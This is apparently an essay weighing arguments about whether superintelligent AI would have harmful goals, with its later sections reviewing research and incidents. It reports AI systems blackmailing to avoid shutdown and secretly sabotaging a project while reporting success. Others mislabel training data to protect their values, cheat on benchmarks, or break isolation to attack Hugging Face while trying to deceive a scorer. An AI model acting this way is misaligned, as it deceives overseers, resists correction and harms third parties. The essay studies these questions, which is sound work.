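Proponents also argue that a superintelligence will probably have a goal incompatible with our survival, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with it. In the general pattern that *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes, we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

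This argument has the same weakness as Turner's count of rearranged rewards, because developers don't pick goals at random. Random strings of letters vastly outnumber English sentences, but language models nearly always write sentences because developers train them to.

A better version counts only the goals that fit the training. "Do what the developers want" and "do whatever earns high marks from the developers" lead to the same behaviour as long as the system can't fool the developers, so a system with either goal would pass the same tests. A system might also pass them if it had a quite different goal and behaved well only to avoid correction. If many more harmful goals than safe ones fit the training, perhaps we should expect a harmful one.

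Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a counting argument about "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk. It holds that there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, whereas an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign motives. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn general rules, which we know is false.

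Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule about rows of ten switches. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible rows, and the developers train it on 1,000 of them. A rule could give any answers on the other 24, so 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, different rules fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is right about all 24 remaining rows. If every rule were equally likely, the network would do no better than guessing on those rows. In practice, a network learning a simple rule, such as "yes if most switches are on", usually does far better, because training is more likely to produce some rules than others.

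Goals need to be weighted in the same way, by how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose a million harmful goals and one safe goal all fit the training. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the chance of the safe goal is about one in a million. If training is ten million times as likely to produce the safe goal as any particular harmful one, the chance is about 91%. The number of harmful goals is the same in both cases, so we can't work out the chance of a safe goal just by counting them.

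Belrose and Pope are right about simple counting, but their comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The 24 new rows of switches are much like the other 1,000, whereas an opportunity to seize power would be very unlike most training tasks. Doing well on familiar problems is therefore weaker evidence about how a system would behave if it had that opportunity. Engineers also learned from earlier networks' failures how to build ones that generalise. They might get fewer chances to learn from harmful goals if a system hides its goals until it is powerful.

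Counting arguments support the conclusion that good behaviour in training doesn't settle which goals a system has. To conclude that those goals are probably harmful, a proponent also has to know which goals training favours.

### Specifying values and caring about them

An older worry is that nobody can write down everything people value. Müller and Cannon mention that Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Similarly, a machine told to cure cancer might kill the patients if its programmer forgot to specify that they should survive.

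Thorstad thinks this worry assumes that a superintelligence would have a very primitive understanding of instructions. He notes that language models already show a good understanding of morality, which makes them much less likely to take advantage of a badly worded goal. This seems right, since someone who asks a current model for advice on making more paperclips doesn't have to tell it to rule out methods that would kill people.

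However, a system can understand what people want without sharing their goals, just as a confidence trickster can understand his victims very well. Language models have made it much easier to tell a machine what we value, but developers still have to make the machine pursue those values. Thorstad accepts that a system's goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new situations, and that misaligned goals may be hard to detect.

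Dung thinks current methods give some reason to expect intelligence and goals to be independent in practice. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a system for almost anything, even something as trivial as a video game score, and even a very sophisticated model can become good at earning that reward. He infers that the reward, rather than the system's intelligence, determines the goal.

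This inference depends on the reward becoming the system's goal, which Turner disputes. Dung also leaves open whether developers could produce the wide range of skills a superintelligence needs regardless of what they reward. A system that only tried to raise its score in one game would have little opportunity to learn diplomacy. Training for broad ability may therefore restrict which goals are likely, though not necessarily to goals that are good for people.

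### How close is close enough

Grace argues that even if training produces goals that differ from the intended ones, small differences may not matter much. People's values already differ, and we don't usually consider it a catastrophe that someone else's values will shape the distant future. If an AI's values were within the range of human values, the outcome might be no worse than we should expect without AI. A wider range of values is also safe enough as long as society gives people good reasons to behave, though she thinks this range is probably smaller for very capable agents.

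She is replying partly to Yudkowsky, who has argued that human value is "fragile" because leaving out one part of it could ruin the rest. For example, an AI that understood happiness but not boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a system that learned from many examples probably wouldn't.

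This is a good reply to the claim that AI will miss something obvious. But searching for the image that scores highest as a face is different from producing a typical face. An image that the system greatly overrates will get the highest score, so the search will tend to find the system's worst mistakes, which rarely come up when it makes typical images.

Suppose an AI judges plans almost perfectly but greatly overrates one bad plan in every million. If it considers 100 plans and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that they include an overrated plan is about 0.01%. If it considers ten million plans, the chance is more than 99.99%, and it will probably choose a bad one. The AI's values are the same in both cases, but searching through more plans makes a small mistake in them far more dangerous.

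Other kinds of mistake are much less serious. If an AI slightly misjudged every plan but never made a huge error, the plan it ranked highest would usually still be good, however many it considered. So whether small differences between an AI's goals and ours are disastrous depends on the kind of mistakes it makes and how thoroughly it searches for plans. Grace doubts that developers will build extremely thorough optimisers, because such systems would be hard to use safely.

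Grace allows that training might produce an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything. How likely this is matters more than how accurately AI can copy human values when it isn't pretending.

She also points out that taking over the world makes sense only for an AI that cares about the distant future. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend time gathering resources for later games. Companies may have little use for AI that plans centuries ahead, although an AI with a goal that covers only the next few years could still do a lot of damage.

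### Whether machines want anything

All these arguments assume that AI systems have goals, and some critics think this is a mistake. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's response to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Chilson writes in his review for Reason that a system needs more than prediction to steer events. It also needs feedback, memory, a way to act, and persistent goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction sometimes requires action, because a system may have to run experiments. Chilson answers that this only shows that systems that can't act will be unable to make some predictions.

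He is right that better prediction doesn't turn a system into an agent. But developers now deliberately add most of the things on his list. The models that AISI tested on simulated networks could act, see the results and change their plans over many hours. They also had a goal throughout the test, since they kept working towards control of the network. It is less clear whether such systems have goals that persist from one task to the next.

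Yudkowsky and Soares say the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. They mean this as a description of its behavior, whatever it may or may not feel, and treat objections to the word as disagreements about definitions. Lawfare reports that they also say developers who train a mind to succeed are training it to want.

Justin Smith-Ruiu, writing in The Hinternet, thinks this answer is too quick. He accuses people who worry about AI of first predicting that machines will develop malign intentions, then retreating to the claim that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. He argues that what we should expect an AI to do depends on whether it is conscious and really wants things.

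Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right about chess. A player who assumes that Stockfish will defend its queen will predict its moves much better than one who doesn't, and doesn't need to know whether the program is conscious. Consciousness could still matter if it affected behaviour, for instance by making a system fear its own end or feel sympathy for others. But then we should be able to see the effects, and a system without consciousness would be just as dangerous if it behaved the same way.

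Stockfish plays chess better than any human, but its goals don't extend beyond the game, which is a problem for using it as an example. It will defend its queen against any attack on the board, but it won't do anything to stop someone unplugging the computer, even though it would then lose the game. So training a system to succeed at a task may only give it goals within that task, and Müller and Cannon's question about how a program comes to take account of things outside its task is still a good one.

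Some tasks, however, require an agent to consider the wider world. An agent that has to run a business for a year would do badly if it ignored threats to its electricity supply or funding. Training on long, open-ended work is therefore more likely to produce dangerous goals than training on chess. This gives proponents a better argument than the comparison with Stockfish, and it doesn't depend on the meaning of "want".

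### Alien goals and merely different ones

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that a superintelligence would be "incomprehensibly alien". She doubts this would be true of systems that learn from human writing. So far, she says, when chatbots have acted against people's interests, their motives have been easy to understand. A chatbot flatters its users because flattery keeps them coming back. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became jealous, as a person might, when it failed.

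Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006 for a different reason. At the time, he expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. The book instead argues that AI will have strange values because developers grow it through training. The conclusion could still be right, but if the old reason no longer applies, the new one has to be enough to support it.

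The argument requires only goals that would make people suffer if a powerful system achieved them, and many such goals are easy to understand. Cortés, for example, wanted gold and glory. One of Grace's examples of a dangerous goal is maximising a company's revenue, which thousands of managers already try to do. A superintelligence might also kill everyone while trying to maximise pleasure, a goal that some philosophers share.

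We can be more confident that a superintelligence would be dangerous if its goals are alien. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with strange purposes would no more happen to create a future full of flourishing people than we would happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. This is a good argument if the machine's goals have nothing to do with people, but it is much weaker if an AI learns from human writing and ends up caring about people to some extent, because our survival would then not depend on a coincidence.

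How much an AI's concern for human welfare would protect people depends on how the AI traded it off against its other goals. Suppose it gave human welfare a weight of 1% and its other goals a combined weight of 99%. If the value of each rose in proportion to the resources spent on it, and a unit of resources achieved as much for either, the AI would spend nothing on people. If value rose with the logarithm of resources, so that each extra unit mattered less, it would spend 1% on people. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that would be ten times what people have now, though the AI would still decide how to spend it.

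## Experiments and incidents: what goals trained systems show

How much a future AI would care about people depends on what training produces, which researchers can study by training a system and then changing its situation. Unwanted behaviour in these experiments may come from the training, from a goal someone wrote into the prompt, or from a scenario that leaves the model few good options. The goal premise is mainly about training, because it predicts that developers will give a system bad goals by accident.

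### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard early example. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

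This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points (10 of them). But "get the coin" and "go right" were equally successful in every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

A program that merely blundered about in the new levels would also miss the coin. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that a program takes. Either it is an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, or it is a device following some fixed set of rules *d*:

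*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>R</sub> *p*(*τ*|*R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*(*τ*|*d*) *η*(*d*)

Here *η* is the prior probability of each reward function or set of rules. A program has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub> on average. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of agency to a program that went efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The sums quickly become too hard to compute in larger environments, but the definition shows that researchers can study a system's goals without asking what it feels.

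Even this small program was hard to describe as having one goal. When the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses moves.

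The misbehaviour came from training, and better training mostly removed it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, even though a program that always went right would then have lost at most about 2% of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the new levels, without further information about rewards.

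So a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, which is an important part of MIRI's case. But the wrong goal was simple and had worked during training, and the remedy, moving the coin in 2% of the training, was easy once the researchers knew that its position mattered. Developers of a superintelligence would have to know which differences between training and deployment mattered before the system encountered them, and they couldn't safely include real opportunities to seize power in its training.

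### Insecure code and malicious answers

Language models can also generalise in unexpected ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed misaligned preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

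Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code, and others on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* says that neither group showed the effect, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says only that the educational framing removed most of it. The insecure code was equally insecure with or without that framing, so the models must have been responding largely to what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

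One explanation is that the new training strengthens a representation of a malicious character that models already have. *Follow the Gradient* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that different kinds of narrow training led to a shared internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than one limited to the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to get a model that learned the task equally well with less broad misalignment, but did not find a convincing one.

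These results support MIRI's claim that developers can get behaviour they never trained for, but they count somewhat against the claim that this behaviour will be alien. A model that writes bad code and then gives malicious advice resembles a villain from the stories in its training data, and a reader of those stories could have guessed roughly what it would do next.

The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became worse on all six benchmarks, by 23.1 percentage points on deception. But among models with publicly available weights, three showed the effect in only one of two training runs and six never showed it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a count of only 2 consistent cases among 12 such models, mostly at the largest sizes, and adds that stopping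 training early removed the effect in one model. The largest models may be the most relevant to superintelligence, however, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made all four large models it tested less aligned.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models with better initial alignment declined more (a correlation of −0.60). Part of this may be a statistical effect, since a model that starts with a higher score can drop further.

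Further training can remove most misaligned behavior without removing its cause. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then did well on the usual tests, but it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often when the prompt resembled the original coding examples. The rate was still only 0.41%. At that rate, a million answers to such prompts would include about 4,100 misaligned ones, which a developer who ran only the usual tests would probably not expect.

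### Blackmail in staged scenarios

In the best-known experiments of 2025, researchers at Anthropic put existing models, with no further training, into fictional workplaces, where some of them blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that the scenarios also included corporate espionage and murder, and that models from across the industry misbehaved. They use "agentic misalignment" to mean that a model acts on its own motives against its user's instructions.

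*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains the behavior of Anthropic's Claude 4 models without assuming that they had acquired a desire to survive. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which they could not send emails or use other tools. In its account, when a prompt gave a model tools, a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs in such stories do.

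Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour belonged to a particular character. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Neither finding is conclusive, since good examples might reduce misbehaviour whatever its original cause.

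The scenario therefore created the conflict, and gaps in training left the model unprepared for it. The prompt can matter even more. *SchemeArena* (2026) varied the pressures and goals that agents faced and measured how often they schemed (pursued a goal covertly). Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate sharply, to between 74% and 81% in four models, all now old. These models would use forbidden means to pursue a goal, but the experimenters had given them that goal.

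The original scenarios no longer produce much blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them, and the models clearly refused in the espionage case. They also refused in the blackmail case, although some reached the length limit before finishing. These refusals are weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because the scenarios are public and developers have had time to prepare for them. The paper says a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

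### Models that acted on their own values

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by testing newer models in different scenarios. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove the internal features that a model uses for introspection. The project's records showed that Gemini had already objected and that the project leader had overruled it. In the main example, Gemini secretly made the procedure do nothing and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

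Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to conceal interference, and it did so in one run. Many of the other models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Twenty runs can't rule out rare sabotage, because a model that sabotages 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

Nobody told Gemini to sabotage anything, so its readiness to do so must have come from training. But the scenario gave it a grievance, and Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately looked for situations in which models would fail, so the rates they report don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

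Their second experiment gives better evidence of goals that come from training. A model acting as a judge read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt added that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to behave the same way.

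Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said instead that transcripts labelled as compliant would be used to discourage behaviour, and was 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so the stated consequence must have influenced the label.

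A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give any label. Lynch and colleagues also tried giving the judges an explicit option to decline. Claude models usually took it, but under the original definition Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, though the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

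This is close to one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, preserving one's final goals, because the judges were protecting a value from training that would have weakened it. The value was neither alien nor obviously bad. The danger is that developers sometimes make mistakes about values, and they increasingly use models to grade the data that would correct those mistakes. A model that gives false labels to protect good values might do the same to protect bad ones.

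Models can also do harm without any such values, by obeying a user. In another scenario, a company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment from investors, and DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs. Training a model to defer more to its users might reduce sabotage but make this kind of failure more common.

### How far training can correct the failures

The strongest evidence that developers can fix such problems comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and asked teams of AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, to find training methods that would reduce each one. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again, for up to two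 days.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across them. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score well.

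The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best-scoring methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. Similar teams later reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

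Half an hour of further training reliably reduced power-seeking and deception, which suggests that they are not deeply rooted in trained systems. This is a good reason to doubt that training inevitably produces bad behaviour. But the further training only made these failures less common, and the agents needed benchmarks that could already detect them. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise.

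Kutasov and colleagues met the same difficulty at Anthropic. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in thousands of situations similar to their tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. This training made little difference on broader tests, however, so it could have hidden the problem more than it solved it. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, produced an equally low rate and better results on the broader tests.

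Some of the automated researchers also cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs (about 38) for this reason. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used data from the benchmarks. Monitoring caught these cases, but some agents had still tried to get the score without doing the work, even though their task was ordinary research.

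### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 agents did something similar on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its private data.

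About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were clearly instructed to use only the specified weakness, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete that way. Agents with these tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and less to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI was not checking how agents got their answers, so they could have cheated successfully without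 attacking anyone.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or private records that might help | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
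| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The investigation lasted six days, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong also criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms for the investigators' access.

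The agents generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack anyway. The LessWrong page describes one that refused because it judged the attack malicious, but one refusal makes little difference when hundreds of other copies are willing.

The agents tampered with some of their own records, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

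### Instrumental reasoning or bad engineering

Someone who accepts the risk argument can read the incident as an example of instrumental convergence. The agents had an ordinary goal, to pass a test, and many of them sought information, credentials and computing resources because these might help, without needing to be given a desire for power.

Self-preservation was less universal than Bostrom's list might suggest. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to gather information for the others. One that expected to fail anyway concluded that its "sacrifice" was rational. This fits the theory quite well, because the theory holds that survival matters only as a means. But it also suggests that the agents were not simply maximising their own scores. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain the behaviour.

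Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, rejects the alarming interpretation. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he calls the incident "a total failure of the test environment" and accuses those responsible of incompetence and negligence. He objects to the idea that a thousand AIs broke out and ran amok, because they were one program running many times. News coverage such as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that escaped OpenAI's control. Kaplan thinks such language credits the agents with intentions they don't have. He also puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien invasion.

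METR's findings support much of Kaplan's engineering diagnosis. The isolation failed, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters for dangerous cyber activity, which would probably have blocked many of the actions. He compares this to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.

The comparison to a car without brakes leaves out the most important fact, which is that the agents kept changing their approach when something blocked them. A car stopped by a wall doesn't look for another road. The agents also divided the work among themselves. Copies of one program can coordinate, and METR found that these agents did, although Kaplan calls talk of collaboration ridiculous because they were the same program. We can describe all this without mentioning intentions. The system selected actions by their expected effect on its score, which makes it an optimiser.

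Instrumental reasoning led the agents to try to attack Hugging Face, and bad engineering made the attack possible. Better isolation would have prevented this attack but not removed the tendency behind it. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

Kaplan is still right that the incident was a long way from human extinction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones on 13 July. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse if it had seemed useful.

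### Unintended means and alien ends

These cases are much clearer evidence of unintended means to given or familiar ends than of alien final goals. None of the systems seems to have pursued anything like paperclips for its own sake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that people had set, and the Claude judges were defending values that most people would recognise.

Tarsney's argument about takeovers implies that an agent has little reason to fight people if it can get what it wants by cooperating. Honest work is usually enough when a task is solvable, but it gains an agent almost nothing when the task is impossible, so even a small chance of cheating successfully is worth pursuing. This may be why the impossible tasks caused so much trouble. Developers can reduce the incentive to cheat by setting better tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck,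 which would be harder to do for a paperclip maximiser.

Most tasks also end, so they lack the long horizon that Grace thinks a takeover requires. For example, once an agent has passed its test, it no longer needs Hugging Face's data.

The first of three reasons not to be too comforted is that some ordinary tasks, such as increasing a company's profits, have no natural end, and more capable agents will have more ways to pursue them, including ways their developers did not think to forbid.

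The second reason is that means and ends are not sharply distinct. Someone who would kill for a promotion has an ordinary ambition, but his willingness to kill also shows that he cares too little about other people's lives. Similarly, agents that understood a rule but treated it mainly as something the scorer might enforce seem to have given the rule itself little weight. A superintelligence whose goals were all familiar could still be disastrous because of what those goals left out.

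These experiments can reveal only goals that affect what a system does while researchers are watching, so they can't rule out a treacherous turn. They give some support to a modest version of the goal premise, that capable systems sometimes use harmful means their developers have forbidden, but they don't show that a superintelligence would probably pursue disastrous ends.

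## Whether hidden goals make the argument untestable

Some critics think Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn makes the whole case for superintelligence risk untestable, because its defenders can dismiss any amount of good behaviour by an AI as pretence.

### Testing an AI before release

An obvious answer to the risk argument is to test an AI before letting it act in the world. As Danaher describes it, developers would keep the AI in a closed environment, called a box, and put it through many simulated situations. If it never harmed anyone, they would release it. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on observation more loosely in 2016 when he was asked about an AI that was wiping out humanity. Swoboda and colleagues report that he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

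Bostrom replies that an AI with harmful goals might behave well until nobody could stop it. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the forum LessWrong, a weak agent may do best by cooperating and trading, and it has to look friendly so that its operators don't shut it down or change its goals. A strong agent can take what it wants and resist its operators, so the same goal can lead to opposite behaviour at different levels of power.

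Bostrom illustrates this with a story about driverless vehicles and military robots that sometimes kill people by mistake, but do so less often as they become more intelligent. People conclude, with good statistical support, that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in an isolated environment, find that its behaviour keeps improving, and release it. The earlier trend was real, but it came from machines that had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.

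An AI doesn't need to care about its own survival to deceive people. If it expected its makers to replace it with a system that had the same goal, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that led them to trust the replacement too much.

In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, so it gives helpful answers and earns money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. A test for deception before that point would find none, because the AI wouldn't have thought of the electrodes. To detect the problem that early, developers would have to notice that the AI's goal was the sponsor's happiness and not what the sponsor wanted, even though both goals had led to the same behaviour so far.

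### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher compares Bostrom's reply to a move in the philosophy of religion. One version of the problem of evil goes as follows:

1. Some suffering seems pointless. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it.
2. So some suffering probably is pointless.
3. A good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it was necessary for a greater good.
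4. So God probably doesn't exist.

Sceptical theists reject the inference from step 1 to step 2. They say that people know only some of the goods and evils that exist, and have no reason to think these are typical of the rest. God might therefore have a reason for the deer's suffering that humans cannot understand.

Testing an AI for safety relies on a similar inference, from "it seems safe" to "it probably is safe". Bostrom objects that the AI may have long-term plans that its present behaviour doesn't reveal. In both cases, a believer defends a claim about a very powerful mind by saying that people can't judge that mind from what they see.

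Danaher admits that the cases differ in three ways, but he thinks the similarity holds despite this. God's power and intelligence are unlimited, while a superintelligence's are only very great. God is also supposed to have created everything, so everything in the world is some evidence about his intentions. Finally, the theist explains away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

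The similarity matters to Danaher because critics say sceptical theism has unacceptable consequences. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. You should obviously help. But if terrible suffering may serve a good you can't understand, then for all you know helping might be a mistake. Sceptical theists have replies, and Danaher doesn't say who is right.

Danaher argues that the treacherous turn spreads doubt in a similar way, though only about AI. Bostrom says that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals, for example by deliberately failing difficult tests. If so, a dangerous AI could already exist. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, might be waiting for the right time to act.

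This leads to a dilemma. If such suspicion is absurd, we should give up or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and keep testing AI carefully, as we do other technology. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is right in a sense but doesn't change how people plan their lives.

If the suspicion is not absurd, Danaher thinks we should worry even more than Bostrom does, stop all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive us. The benefits of AI would not answer the suspicion, because a system that was patiently deceiving us would provide benefits too.

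Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions. He says the choice depends on the standard for taking a possibility seriously, which the debate has never settled. In a footnote, he suggests that an infinitesimal chance of catastrophe isn't enough to meet that standard, but a 5% or 10% chance may be.

### Deception with a known mechanism

The comparison is weakest where it treats the two hidden reasons as equally mysterious. Sceptical theists can't say what good the deer's suffering might serve, whereas Bostrom can explain that an AI would hide its goal because people would otherwise stop it. People hide their goals for the same reason. Kim Philby spent years as a senior British intelligence officer while secretly working for the Soviet Union, and his good work for Britain helped keep him in a position to betray it.

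Even a simple machine can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Engineers designed this deception, whereas the worry about AI is that a system might deceive its testers on its own. But the case shows that there can be ordinary reasons, which don't depend on Hume's philosophy, why passing every test is poor evidence of how a machine behaves outside them.

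This also answers Danaher's question about Watson. To plan a treacherous turn, a system needs a goal that lasts beyond the test, some understanding that people are testing it, and the ability to plan around them. Watson, a quiz program, had none of these. So we can take the treacherous turn seriously for some systems without suspecting every machine, by asking whether a particular system has the necessary abilities. A reasonable standard of the kind Danaher wants would be that a scenario should affect our decisions when someone can name the abilities it requires and there is evidence that a system has them or soon will.

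This standard is harder to apply if, as Bostrom suggests, an AI might hide those abilities. But an AI can't hide an ability skilfully until it has learned to hide things. In a passage Danaher quotes, Bostrom allows for a brief moment, the "conception of deception", before an AI starts concealing the evidence. If AI improves gradually over many models, this period could last for years and include many clumsy attempts. Developers have already caught some, such as Gemini's secret interference with a fictional research project.

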